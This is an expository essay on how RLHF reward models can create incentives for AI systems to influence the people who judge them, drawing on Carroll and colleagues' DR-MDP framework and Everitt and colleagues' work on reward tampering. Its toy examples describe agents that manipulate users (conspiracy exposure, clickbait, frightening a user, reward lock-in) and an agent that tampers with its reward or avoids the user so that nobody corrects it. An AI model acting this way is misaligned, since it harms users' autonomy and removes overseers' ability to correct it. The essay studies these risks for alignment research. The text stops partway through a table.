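# Influence incentives in reward modelling when idealised assumptions fail

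## Reward modelling and the people behind the reward

Reward modelling trains an AI system on a goal that nobody can write down as a formula. People judge samples of the system's behaviour, and a statistical model, called the reward model, learns to predict their judgements as a numerical score. Further training then adjusts the system's behaviour to score as high as possible. The method belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error against a numerical reward. It is now a standard part of training chatbots, where it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

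Reward models learn from people's judgements, which can change. A long conversation can shift what someone believes or wants, and therefore how she judges the next one. A system whose reward depends on her judgements might then get more reward by changing her than by serving her better. An obvious precaution is to train the reward model once, before any of this can happen, and then keep it fixed. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) built a formal model of people whose judgements an AI system can change, and used it to examine this and several other precautions.

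### Learning a reward, then optimising it

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, divided the training problem into learning what to achieve, from the user's feedback, and learning how to achieve it, by reinforcement learning on the reward derived from that feedback. This approach assumes that, for many tasks, people find it easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce the right behaviour. For example, someone who cannot program a simulated robot to do a backflip can still tell which of two attempts looks more like one.

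The backflip is a real case. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained one from about an hour of human feedback. In their experiments people watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better clip, declared a tie or said that they could not compare the two. Let $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ be two such clips, each a sequence of observations $o$ and actions $a$, and let $\hat r$ be the reward model, which assigns a number to every pair of observation and action. The probability that a person prefers $\sigma^1$ is then assumed to be

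$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952 as a way of turning pairwise comparisons into scores. Chess ratings work on a similar principle. Only the gap between the two totals matters: equal totals give 50 per cent, a lead of one point gives about 73 per cent, and a lead of three gives about 95. Training then looks for the $\hat r$ that makes the recorded answers as probable as possible, by minimising

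$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum_{(\sigma^1,\sigma^2,\mu)} \Big( \mu(1)\log \hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] + \mu(2)\log \hat P[\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1] \Big)$$

where $\mu$ encodes the answer, with all its weight on the preferred clip or half on each for a tie.

Neither formula has a variable for the person who answered. Both sum over labels from people with different tastes, and from the same person on good and bad days, as though a single scorer had given them all. Christiano and colleagues did allow for human error by assuming a 10 per cent chance that the person answers at random. This treats inconsistency as noise and doesn't account for a person who answers differently because something has changed her mind.

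The model remains in use. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) fits it to comparisons of a simulated robot arm's attempts at a task. A vision-language model, an AI system that handles both images and text, provides the labels. Feedback therefore need not come from humans, though the cases that matter here all involve people.

Once there is a reward model, the remaining problem is ordinary reinforcement learning. A policy $\pi$, the rule by which the system chooses its actions, gets adjusted towards the largest expected sum of predicted rewards:

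$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \hat r(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

Here $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, and the horizon $H$ is the number of steps that count. Because the policy maximises a sum, the best policy can include a step that scores badly if it leads to high scores later. This makes reinforcement learning good at planning, but it could also make it worthwhile to take low-scoring steps that change someone's mind.

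### What a static reward holds fixed

Learning the reward model first and optimising the policy afterwards is partly an idealisation. Leike and colleagues describe the two processes as running concurrently, with the user in the loop throughout, and Christiano and colleagues kept updating their reward model while the policy trained. They did this because a policy tends to find and exploit the mistakes of a reward model that has stopped learning. Leike and colleagues reproduce a 2018 result from Ibarz and colleagues, who froze a fully trained reward model for an Atari game and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The agent's score according to the reward model rose during training, while its score in the actual game collapsed.

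The strict two-phase reading, in which the reward is static, is one that Carroll and colleagues offer as one possible interpretation of reward modelling. A frozen reward model may be a poor guide to what people want, as the Atari result suggests, but it does close off an obvious route to influence. Among the ways in which a system might interfere with its own reward, Leike and colleagues list tampering with the feedback from which the reward model learns. If no further feedback goes in, tampering with it gains nothing. (Developers who later retrain the reward model open the route again.)

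Freezing the reward model keeps the scoring function constant, so the same transcript gets the same score throughout policy training. People can still change. A user can come away from a conversation with new beliefs, and an annotator whom the developer asks again next year may give a different answer, which the frozen function will not register. The policy's actions also help determine the situations the system gets into, including what users say and do, so the system can still steer the conversations that the frozen function scores.

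### User, annotator, principal

"The people behind the reward" can mean users, annotators or principals. Suppose a clinic offers its patients a therapy chatbot. It hires contractors to read pairs of replies and pick the better one, fits a reward model to their choices and trains the chatbot on it. The patient who talks to the chatbot is the user. The contractors, who provide the feedback, are annotators. The clinic's director, who decided what the chatbot is for, is a principal, meaning someone whose wishes it should serve. A patient may also be a principal if the clinic's aim is to give patients what they want, but using the chatbot does not by itself make someone a principal.

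These people can easily disagree. The reward model learns from the contractor, who may like the warmest reply after spending half a minute on a transcript. The patient may like it too, but the director may care mostly about whether the patient still needs the chatbot in a year.

Much of the theory merges the roles of user, annotator and principal. Leike and colleagues consider a single agent and a single user who also gives the feedback, and they explicitly set aside the question of whose preferences should count. Carroll and colleagues' example is a therapy chatbot whose reward model is personal to one user, Charlie, and initially reflects his preferences. Charlie fills all three roles. By contrast, the contractors in Christiano and colleagues' experiments judged simulated robots and Atari games that had no users. Anyone who argues that a system would gain by "influencing people" has to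 specify which people, because changing the user and changing the annotator affect the reward by different routes, if at all.

### A decision problem in which the judge can change

The standard mathematical setting for reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state, and one reward function that scores every step from beginning to end. Carroll and colleagues change the last part. In their dynamic-reward MDP, or DR-MDP, the scoring depends on the person's cognitive state, written $\theta$, which covers everything in her that affects how she judges behaviour: preferences, beliefs, moods. Formally a DR-MDP is a tuple $\langle S, \Theta, A, T, R_\theta\rangle$, where

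- $S$ is the set of external states, such as the conversation so far;
- $\Theta$ is the set of cognitive states that the person could come to be in;
- $A$ is the set of actions open to the system, such as its possible replies;
- $T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$ is the probability of the next external state and the next cognitive state, given the present ones and the system's action;
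- $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ is a family of reward functions, one for each $\theta$.

The model represents influence by making the person's next cognitive state, $\theta_{t+1}$, depend on the action $a_t$. A policy influences someone if her cognitive state evolves differently under that policy than it would under a policy of doing nothing.

Carroll and colleagues informally define a person's reward function as whatever the best available reward-learning technique would output if applied to her in her present state. Under this definition, a person's reward function can change when she has just eaten and declines breakfast, even though her values are the same. Carroll and colleagues agree that it would be odd to count satiety, or a corrected belief, as a change in what a person wants, but they argue that existing reward-learning methods cannot separate the two. For example, these methods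 can infer from a weak chess player's moves that he is trying to lose. The broad definition is useful for studying influence because flattery that lifts an annotator's mood can raise a rating, just as an argument that changes her mind can.

Treating $\theta$ separately, rather than folding it into the state and keeping a single reward function, lets the model represent people's views about situations in which they would be different. $R_\theta$ is defined for every transition, including those that take place while the person is in some other cognitive state, so the model can express that Bob today objects to what would happen to a Bob who had stopped objecting. Folding $\theta$ into the state hides that disagreement, and the most natural way of doing it evaluates each transition by the preferences Bob has at the time.

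When no policy is best under every reward function in $\Theta$, somebody has to choose whose judgement counts. Four such choices recur below. In each case, the policy maximises the expected value of the sum.

| Objective | Sum to maximise | Who judges step $t$ |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | $\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_0}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$ | the person as she was at the start |
| Real-time reward | $\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$ | the person as she is at that step |
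| Final reward | $\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_H}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$ | the person as she is at the end |
| Privileged reward | $\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta^*}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$ | one chosen $\theta^*$, whoever holds it |

The formulas differ only in a subscript, but that subscript can change how an action scores. Suppose a patient has withdrawn from her friends and likes it that way. In the first session the chatbot urges her to ring one of them, which she resents at the time but is glad of some months later. The initial-reward and real-time objectives both give that first push a low score, although the real-time objective would score a similar push in a later session by her view at that time, which is more favourable. The final-reward objective gives even the first push a high score. Under a privileged reward, the score depends on which $\theta^*$ the designer picked. It might be the judgement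 of a hypothetical, ideally informed patient, or it might be $\theta_0$, in which case the privileged and initial rewards coincide.

Carroll and colleagues match these objectives to existing practices, but caution that the matches are rough. Training a recommender system on clicks by reinforcement learning resembles the real-time reward objective, because each click comes from the person as she is at that moment. Having an annotator read a whole reply before judging it resembles the final reward objective. Learning a static reward model from a user at the outset and then optimising it, as the developer does with Charlie, resembles the initial reward objective.

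### Bob and the conspiracy theories

The incentive to influence people is clearest under the real-time objective. In Carroll and colleagues' running example, an AI system can either expose Bob to conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob starts in a natural cognitive state. Exposure makes him a conspiracy theorist, and he returns to his natural state if the system then does nothing. In his natural state, Bob never wants to see such material, even if he became a conspiracy theorist, but once influenced he always wants to see it.

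In his natural state Bob scores an exposure at $-100$. Once influenced, he scores it at $+100$. Under the real-time objective each step takes its score from the Bob who is present, so a policy of exposing him at every step pays the penalty once and collects the bonus ever after:

$$-100 + 100(H-1)$$

Suppose that doing nothing is worth zero. Influence then scores 100 points less than doing nothing over one step and the same over two. From $H = 3$ it scores more, and the margin grows by 100 points with each further step. The result does not depend on the zero, which is chosen for convenience, as the last column shows for the case where Bob gets ten points of satisfaction from each step in which the system leaves him alone.

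| Horizon $H$ | Exposure at every step | Inaction, 0 per step | Inaction, 10 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 0 | 100 |

More generally, suppose influencing the person gives a reward of $-c$ in the first step and $g$ in each later step, while leaving them alone gives $b$ per step. Influence then yields more total reward whenever $g > b$ and $H > (c+g)/(g-b)$. A larger initial objection only lengthens the horizon required. Carroll and colleagues prove a similar result for a wider class of problems with finitely many states, no randomness, and two cognitive states, where the person cannot return from the influenced one. If the long-run average reward after the change exceeds the best average available without it, then every policy that is optimal for real-time reward will bring about the change when the horizon is long enough.

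A defender of the real-time objective can answer that if Bob's scores are right, he really is better off as a conspiracy theorist, and if that seems absurd, natural Bob's $-100$ must have been too mild. He should have objected in proportion to how long the change would last. If he had given the first exposure $-100H$, influencing him would never increase the total reward. But Carroll and colleagues point out that this amounts to strategic voting between two versions of one man. Influenced Bob could inflate his own score in reply, natural Bob could then exaggerate his objection further, and the escalation would never end. Adding their scores also assumes that a point from one Bob is worth the same as a point from the other, and nothing in the feedback establishes that.

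They also give an example in which both of a person's cognitive states prefer inaction to influence by five points. The first state scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, while the second scores them at 25 and 20. Over three steps, constant inaction earns 15, but influencing the person twice and then stopping earns $0 + 20 + 25 = 45$. The real-time objective favours influence because the second state gives everything higher scores, as an annotator in a generous mood would.

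Influence is not bad in itself. Carroll and colleagues retell the conspiracy example with the same mathematics, but now an AI personal trainer can nudge Diana, who is tired and on the couch, into exercise that she does not want now but will want once she has started. Many people who recoil at what happens to Bob would be content with what happens to Diana, and a therapy chatbot has to change some patients' outlooks to do its job well. The real-time objective is a problem because it evaluates Bob's and Diana's cases the same way.

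In both stories, influencing the person also raises the reward because the changed person does the scoring. Under a static reward learned from Bob beforehand, every exposure would still subtract 100 points, however much he had come to enjoy it, so the best policy would be to leave him alone. Bob's example doesn't settle whether a static reward removes the incentive to influence people in general.

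## Does a static reward remove the incentive to influence people?

Holding Bob's natural reward function fixed protected him from the conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues reject the generalisation that if a reward ignores every change in a person, no policy can raise its score by changing her, and so the incentive to influence her disappears. They describe this as the intuition behind the initial-reward objective. Three years earlier, *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) had defended a closely related claim, with an argument that is sound under its stated assumptions. The two papers can both be right because they mean different things by "incentive".

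### Two meanings of "incentive"

According to Everitt and colleagues, an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases the reward it observes. *Agent Incentives* (2021) defines a formal counterpart, the instrumental control incentive. Carroll and colleagues paraphrase this definition for a person who can change. The agent has such an incentive over the person's sequence of cognitive states if it could get a different utility from that of its optimal policy by also setting that sequence independently.

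We can test for a direct incentive by imagining that the agent has a separate dial for the person's state of mind. The agent has a direct incentive to influence her if turning the dial would change its reward and its ordinary actions can also affect her state of mind, because influencing her is then a possible means to reward. If turning the dial would leave the reward unchanged, the agent has no such incentive.

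The condition about ordinary actions corrects an older definition. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) attributed an "intervention incentive" on a variable $X$ to an agent whenever the power to set $X$ would raise the best utility it could reach:

$$\max_{\pi,\,c^X} V^{\pi,\,c^X} > \max_{\pi'} V^{\pi'}$$

Here $V^{\pi}$ is the expected utility of policy $\pi$, and $c^X$ is a rule the agent uses to set $X$. Under that definition, an irrigation robot has an incentive to intervene on the weather. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) pointed out that the definition covered events the agent could not feasibly bring about, and so overstated the incentives that shape the agent's policy.

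All these works use causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects and special nodes mark the agent's decisions and its utility. An agent can have a direct incentive to influence a variable as a means to reward only if the variable lies on a chain of arrows from a decision to a utility node. Even then, it may have no such incentive, because the effect along the chain may be zero. The diagram also has to be right. *Agent Incentives* draws the same situation in two ways that each count as causal by some standard in the literature, but only one gives the correct incentives.

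Carroll and colleagues' definition depends only on what happens to the person, by whatever route. Write $\xi^\theta = (\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1})$ for her sequence of cognitive states and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ for the inaction policy. An objective creates an influence incentive if

$$\mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi^*) \neq \mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

for every policy $\pi^*$ that is optimal for it. The word "every" makes this strict in one respect, since a single optimal policy that lets her mind develop as it would have anyway is enough to defeat the claim. In other respects the definition is very broad. Any difference between the two distributions counts, however small and however welcome, and it need not have helped the score.

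Carroll and colleagues show how the definitions differ with an example in which a policy earns reward only for being random. The best such policy picks each of its actions with equal probability. Suppose that at every step it can either expose Bob to conspiracy theories or do nothing. After five steps, the chance that he has escaped exposure is $1/2^5$, or about 3 per cent. It would have been 100 per cent under inaction, so the objective creates an influence incentive by Carroll and colleagues' definition. But it creates no direct incentive, because the agent's reward depends only on how randomly it acts, and it would gain nothing from being able to control Bob's beliefs.

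On the causal view, the agent's influence on Bob is an accidental side effect. Carroll and colleagues agree that the agent is not "intentionally" influencing anyone. They keep the word "incentive" because successfully optimising this objective in Bob's world will change Bob.

### The causal path that a static reward cuts

The case for a static reward comes from work on a slightly different problem. Everitt and colleagues were worried about agents that tamper with their own reward function, which they picture as a program running on a nearby computer. They illustrate it with a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The reward at each step is

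$$R_t = \Theta_{\text{diamond}} \cdot (\text{diamonds in the goal area}) + \Theta_{\text{rock}} \cdot (\text{rocks in the goal area})$$

Each of the two parameters flips between $-1$ and $+1$ whenever the agent stands on a certain tile. The designer wants diamonds, but the program starts out rewarding rocks and is corrected only if the agent walks past the user. Everitt and colleagues compare three agents. In what follows, $\Theta_t$ is the reward function in force at step $t$, and the agent is choosing its action at step $k$.

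| Agent | What it maximises at step $k$ | What it does in the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $\sum_t R(S_t; \Theta_t)$ | Sets both parameters to $+1$, then collects rocks and diamonds alike |
| Considers time-inconsistency | $\sum_t R(S_t; \Theta_k)$, expecting its later actions to follow later reward functions | Leaves the parameters alone but avoids the user, so that nobody corrects it |
| Ignores time-inconsistency | $\sum_t R(S_t; \Theta_k)$, planning as if all its later actions would follow $\Theta_k$ too | Neither avoids the user nor touches the parameters |

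For the standard agent, a causal chain runs from its first action through the next reward function to the next reward, $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2$. Scoring the whole future by the current reward function removes the arrow from $\Theta_2$ to $R_2$, but a longer chain remains, $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R_3$. A changed reward function would make the agent act differently later, and worse by the standard of its current function, so an agent that foresees this protects its current function. The third agent plans as though $\Theta_2$ would have no effect on its later actions, which removes the longer chain too. No path from action to reward then passes through the reward function, so the agent has no direct incentive to change or preserve it.

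Carroll and colleagues call agents of the third kind "TI-unaware" (TI stands for time-inconsistency) and treat reward modelling that follows this pattern as essentially the initial-reward objective. If the developer never updates the reward model, the agent's reward function never changes, so the agent has no change to prevent or bring about.

The same approach works when the person changes. Under the real-time objective, the system's action affects Bob's next cognitive state, which in turn affects the score because Bob does the scoring in that state. If $R_{\theta_0}$ replaces $R_{\theta_t}$ throughout, his next cognitive state no longer affects the score. Everitt and colleagues conclude that an agent of this kind has no instrumental goal to obtain a different objective by influencing the user.

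This conclusion holds only if the reward function is state-based, meaning that the score it gives a state does not depend on which reward function is in force when that state occurs. The reward function must also be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's own actions. Everitt and colleagues give an example in which others can see the agent's reward function, so the agent may gain by altering it to convince them that the agent is inclined to cooperate.

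A program on a server may well be private. A person's mind is not, because what Bob believes affects what he types, whom he argues with and whether he comes back tomorrow. A DR-MDP allows for this, since the next external state can depend on the present cognitive state. That leaves a chain which freezing the reward does not touch:

$$a_t \to \theta_{t+1} \to s_{t+2} \to R_{\theta_0}$$

A static reward removes the incentive to influence a person in order to change how outcomes are evaluated. But she is also part of what is evaluated, so if her behaviour earns reward, changing her mind can still be a way to increase reward. Carroll and colleagues write that the initial-reward objective removes "direct" influence incentives. That is too strong as a general claim, because two of their own examples, described below, are counterexamples.

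### Reward lock-in

So far Bob has started in his natural state. Suppose instead that the developer learns his reward function after he has become a conspiracy theorist. The static reward then gives $+100$ to every exposure, and the best policy exposes him at every step. Left alone, Bob would return to his natural state. If he did so by chance, the best policy would be to make him a conspiracy theorist again, even if he now objected.

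Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They adapted the term from "value lock-in", which other writers use for the possibility that advanced AI might fix the values of whole societies in place. In reward lock-in, an AI system unnaturally keeps one person in the cognitive state that the developer happened to measure. The conspiracy theories are a dramatic example, and Charlie's therapy chatbot is a more ordinary one. If Charlie endorses unhealthy patterns of thought when the developer fits the reward model, the chatbot would probably encourage them, even if he was bound to question them later.

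Bob's lock-in is an influence incentive by Carroll and colleagues' definition, because he would have changed under inaction but does not change under any optimal policy. The incentive is not direct. The static reward for showing Bob the material is the same whether he is still a believer or has come to hate it, so his continued belief is a by-product.

In other cases keeping the person as she is does pay. Carroll and colleagues reason through a version of *Overcooked*, a game in which a human and a robot cook together. The human cares about the score and also about which job she does, so her reward function is

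$$R_\theta = \Delta_{\text{score}} + \theta \cdot [\text{onion delivered}] + (1-\theta) \cdot [\text{plate delivered}]$$

where each bracket is worth 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Doing a job makes her like it more: each onion she delivers moves $\theta$ halfway to 1, and each plate moves it halfway to 0. She starts at $\theta = 0$, caring only for plates. One day she wanders to the far corner of the kitchen, finds nothing to do there, and notices that she could drop an onion into a pot on her way back and raise the score at almost no cost.

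A robot that maximises her initial reward function has reason to stop her from trying an onion. One onion would take her to $\theta = 1/2$, and having discovered that she likes onions, she would want to spend more of her time on them, but the initial function gives no points for enjoying them. Blocking the onion keeps her preference unchanged, which affects her later choice of job and therefore the score. The robot would benefit from being able to set $\theta$ directly, so it has a direct incentive to influence her preference even though the reward is static. Its position resembles that of the grid agent that avoided the user to protect its future actions, except that the future actions here are the human's.

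### The writer's curse

Optimising a static reward can turn the person from whom the developer learned it into someone else, though lock-in might suggest that it would at least respect her by keeping her as she was. Carroll and colleagues show this with a story adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy, but he does nothing about it. His AI assistant could motivate him to start, but he will dislike the life once he is living it. Carroll and colleagues put that dissatisfaction at $-10$ per step. Suppose also that Derek initially values each step spent on poetry at $+10$ and inaction at 0, and that the assistant has five steps.

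| Step | Score by Derek's initial judgement | Score by his judgement at that step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +10 | +10 |
| 2 | +10 | −10 |
| 3 | +10 | −10 |
| 4 | +10 | −10 |
| 5 | +10 | −10 |
| Total | 50 | −30 |

The static reward uses only the middle column, where a life of poetry scores 50 points more than inaction, so the optimal policy makes Derek a poet and keeps encouraging him to remain one. Each further step adds 10 to the static total and subtracts 10 from Derek's own running total. The gap between the two totals can be arbitrarily large. If Derek the poet scored his days at $-1{,}000$ rather than $-10$, the static total would still be 50, but his own running total would be $-3{,}990$.

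The assistant has no direct incentive to make Derek hate his life. If it could change his attitude to poetry directly while he kept writing, its score would stay the same, because a contented poet and a wretched one both score 50. But every optimal policy leads him to hate his life, and inaction would not, so the assistant does have an influence incentive by Carroll and colleagues' definition.

One might reply that this is what Derek asked for. He wanted to be a poet *even if it made him unhappy*, and plenty of people would say that an assistant fails him if it talks him out of that or quietly lets the ambition lapse. This objection has some merit. The total of $-30$ is also weaker evidence than it seems, because it adds the scores of two different Dereks, and the objection to adding the two Bobs' scores applies here too. Carroll and colleagues concede that real-time reward is a limited measure.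 They claim only that it matters if a system leads someone into constant dissatisfaction for the sake of a goal he no longer holds. That claim does not depend on adding scores, because from the second step onwards the only Derek who exists wants to stop, and the static reward cannot reflect this.

Even if the chosen $\theta^*$ is a wiser judge, a privileged reward can still create an incentive to influence the person, because the situations that $\theta^*$ ranks highest may be ones in which the person no longer has $\theta^*$.

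In Derek's story, the change of heart only accompanies the poetry. Carroll and colleagues note that reaching the best-scoring situation may instead require changing the person, and they give an example that they admit is implausible. A man drinks one unit of water a day and would like to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. His assistant can frighten him about dehydration until he aims for three. He then drinks two, which is perfect by his initial judgement, so the score rises from $-1$ to 0. But he is now anxious and still short of his target, and by his new judgement the same two units are worth $-5$. The assistant can reach the higher score only by frightening him, so it has a direct incentive to influence him even though the reward is static. Doing so moves him away from the state in which the developer measured him.

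Freezing the reward can even create an influence incentive that the real-time objective would have avoided. Suppose a recommender system can serve either ordinary news or clickbait. A new user scores clickbait higher, but it leaves her disillusioned with the recommendations, and she then scores everything lower. Over a long enough horizon, the real-time objective includes that loss, so its best policy is to serve only news. A reward frozen at the new user's judgement keeps scoring clickbait higher, so its best policy is to serve clickbait at every step. The static reward ignores changes in her judgement, which removes opportunities for manipulation but also discards the useful warning her disillusionment provides.

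### Scoring by the person she would have become

If the trouble is that $\theta_0$ goes stale, an alternative is to let the judge change, but only in ways that the system did not cause. Carroll, Dragan, Russell and Hadfield-Menell put forward a proposal of this kind for recommender systems in 2022 under the name of natural shifts. In the notation of a DR-MDP, the policy maximises the expected value of

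$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \sum_{\theta} \mathbb{P}(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\, R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Each step gets its score from the person as she would probably have been at that time if the system had done nothing. Everitt and colleagues discuss an earlier, related approach, in which the agent optimises the reward function the user would have ended up giving it under some fixed, safe policy.

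Accounting for natural shifts greatly weakens the incentive to keep Bob a conspiracy theorist when he starts out as one. Left alone, he would be back to normal after one step, so his natural self judges the actions from the second step on. If inaction is worth 0 to either Bob, constant exposure over five steps earns $100 - 400 = -300$, compared with 500 under the static reward. The best policy exposes him once, for 100 points, and then stops, which delays his recovery by a step instead of preventing it.

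These objectives don't help in Derek's case. Left alone, he never becomes a poet and never loses the ambition, so his ambitious self evaluates every step and the total for poetry is still 50. The clickbait problem also remains, since a user who has only ever seen news is still a new user who likes clickbait. Carroll and colleagues add that the objective no longer includes the goal of helping people judge better than they would have unaided. For example, if a therapy patient would have become more isolated without treatment, her treatment would be scored by that more isolated self.

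*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes training an agent on only some of the causal effects of its actions. The designer marks part of the world as "delicate", meaning that the agent should not use it as a means to an end, and excludes any effects that pass through that part. In a toy game, an agent can reach an ice cream by a long route, worth 1 point, or a short one, worth 10. A person may be standing in the short route, which makes it worth 0 unless the agent pushes him aside. If the designer marks the person's condition as delicate, the agent is rewarded as though it had not pushed him. Pushing then earns nothing, so the long route is better.

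Applied to people's minds, path-specific objectives can remove direct incentives that run through a person's behaviour, which a static reward leaves in place. If the designer marks the whole of $\theta$ as delicate, the training signal for the water drinker is computed as if his target stays at two units whatever the assistant tells him. He would then go on drinking one, so the assistant gains nothing by frightening him. The cook's robot loses its reason to block the onion in the same way.

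Derek's case is harder because, in Carroll and colleagues' formal version, the assistant's action both makes him a poet and changes his reward function, and the poetry does not depend on that change. Removing effects that pass through his mind therefore leaves the points for poetry in place. Motivating him could itself be counted as an effect on his mind, which would remove the points, but then the designer has to decide which parts of his motivation are delicate. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt call such choices complicated ethical decisions. They also warn that the method needs at least partial observation of the delicate state, which is hard when that state is what someone believes.

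### How much depends on stability

Removing a system's direct incentive to change people makes them safe only if the system will mostly leave them unharmed without that incentive. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt call this condition stability. The delicate part of the world is stable if behaviour that isn't incentivised to affect it is safe for it.

The coin-tossing policy gives a rough test of stability. Bob fails it because a single exposure converts him, and five tosses give a 97 per cent chance of at least one. If it took five exposures in a row to convert him, the same five tosses would convert him only 3 per cent of the time, and one might reasonably call him stable against random behaviour. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt accept that stability is a matter of degree and an empirical question. It seems hard to prove, though a single example can disprove it, because anything an agent can manipulate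 at all will be unstable under *some* behaviour. The plausible candidates they suggest are parts of the world that designers can isolate, such as the implementation of a reward function, and parts that already withstand competitive pressure, such as political preferences.

Safety under random behaviour is also a weak test, because an optimised policy pushes steadily towards whatever scores well. If that happens to be bad for someone, the policy will keep pushing her into harm even though it has no incentive to harm her. Derek might survive years of an assistant that behaved at random, but the one that optimises his initial ambition makes him miserable by the second step. A static reward is safe on the causal argument only if people are stable under sustained optimisation of something else, which is a considerably stronger condition than stability under random behaviour.

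There is little evidence on real people. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt built a simulated recommender system, which Carroll and colleagues cite against them as a demonstration that many real-world domains do not appear to be stable. The citation is fair, since the method's own proponents produced the simulation. It shows that influence can persist after the incentive is removed. But it is mainly evidence about simulated users, whose preferences change however the programmers chose, and no simulation of this kind can establish how often that happens with users of real recommender systems.

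The dispute about static rewards therefore depends partly on which definition is used. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the incentive disappears, but they are considering instrumental goals. Their conclusion holds when the reward function is private and state-based, and they explicitly leave side effects to future work. Carroll and colleagues' conclusion that an incentive remains requires only the broader definition, which counts both Bob's lock-in and Derek's poetry. Under the causal definition, those two cases do not count, and the objection to static rewards rests on the cook and the water drinker, whose behaviour earns the points.

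Carroll and colleagues' definition suits a developer who wants to know whether people will end up different, since an accidental change leaves a person no better off than a deliberate one. But it also makes their conclusion rather easy to reach. A cognitive state includes beliefs, so a chatbot influences someone when it correctly tells her when her train leaves, and almost any objective that rewards useful conversation will create an influence incentive. The examples of Bob and Derek are persuasive because they come to object to what is happening to them, which the definition does not require.

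Carroll and colleagues consider an objective that forbids influence outright. It allows only policies under which the person's cognitive states evolve exactly as they would if the system did nothing. This removes the influence incentive by construction, but it would make a poor design rule because in most of their examples the only policy it recommends is to do nothing.

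## The three assumptions behind the idealised analysis

Bob was safe under a static reward because the developer had fitted it only to natural Bob. Suppose the developer instead collects his feedback over a trial period in which the system sometimes exposes him to conspiracy theories, and gives the reward model a record of what he has just seen. The reward model learns to score an exposure at natural Bob's −100 if the record shows no recent exposure, and at influenced Bob's +100 if it does. Even if the developer then freezes the reward model, the best policy over three or more steps is to convert Bob and keep exposing him, as it is under the real-time objective.

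Even when a reward model is frozen, whose judgement it applies therefore depends on who gave the feedback, their state of mind at the time, and whether the model's inputs reveal these facts. In an appendix, Carroll and colleagues set out three assumptions under which reward modelling corresponds to a definite DR-MDP objective, then reason about what happens when they fail. They call their proof informal and say that technical precision is not their main aim there, so the argument needs checking step by step.

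### What each assumption is for

The state-expressivity assumption is that each external state $s$ contains enough information to determine the cognitive state $\theta$ of the person giving the feedback, so $\theta_t = g(s_t)$ for some function $g$. The reward model and the policy take $s$ as input but not $\theta$. If the assumption holds, their outputs can still depend on $\theta$ through $s$. Carroll and colleagues consider the assumption fairly reasonable for a recommender system, which has a long record of the user's likes and comments, but less realistic when the annotator is judging somebody else's interaction.

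The shared-dynamics assumption is that the transition rule $T$ is the same for everyone. People may start out in different situations and with different views, but if two people have the same $s$ and $\theta$, any given action gives them the same probability of reaching any given next state. They also have the same reward function, since $\theta$ determines it, so the system does not need to distinguish between them. A developer can also find out how Bob would judge things after a conversion by asking someone who has already converted. Carroll and colleagues sketch an algorithm that does this. It groups people by $\theta$, learns one reward function per group, and estimates from recorded interactions how people move between groups.

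This assumption is demanding because $\theta$, by definition, covers whatever affects how a person judges behaviour now, which need not include how easily she changes her mind. Two people could rate every reply identically and still differ in how suggestible they are.

The coverage assumption is that policy training covers enough of the space of initial states and cognitive states, $\Theta \times S$, and that the learned reward $\hat R$ is accurate enough over that space for the training to work. Users in deployment will have different starting points from the people who gave feedback, and the policy is expected to work for them too because of this assumption. Carroll and colleagues think the assumption is more plausible when many different people give feedback.

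### Which objective a frozen reward model represents

Under these assumptions, Carroll and colleagues claim (Claim 2) that the learned reward $\hat R(s,a,s')$ equals $\hat R_\theta(s,a,s')$ for some $\theta$, which depends on how the developer collected the feedback. Training a policy to maximise $\sum_t \hat R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$ then implicitly maximises $\sum_t \hat R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$. They also claim that the policy should behave in deployment much as it would if the developer had modelled $\theta$ explicitly. They consider three cases but do not say that these are exhaustive.

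| Whose judgement the feedback records | What the reward model learns | Resulting objective |
|---|---|---|
| The current cognitive state, $\theta_t$ | $\hat R_{\theta_t}$ | Real-time reward |
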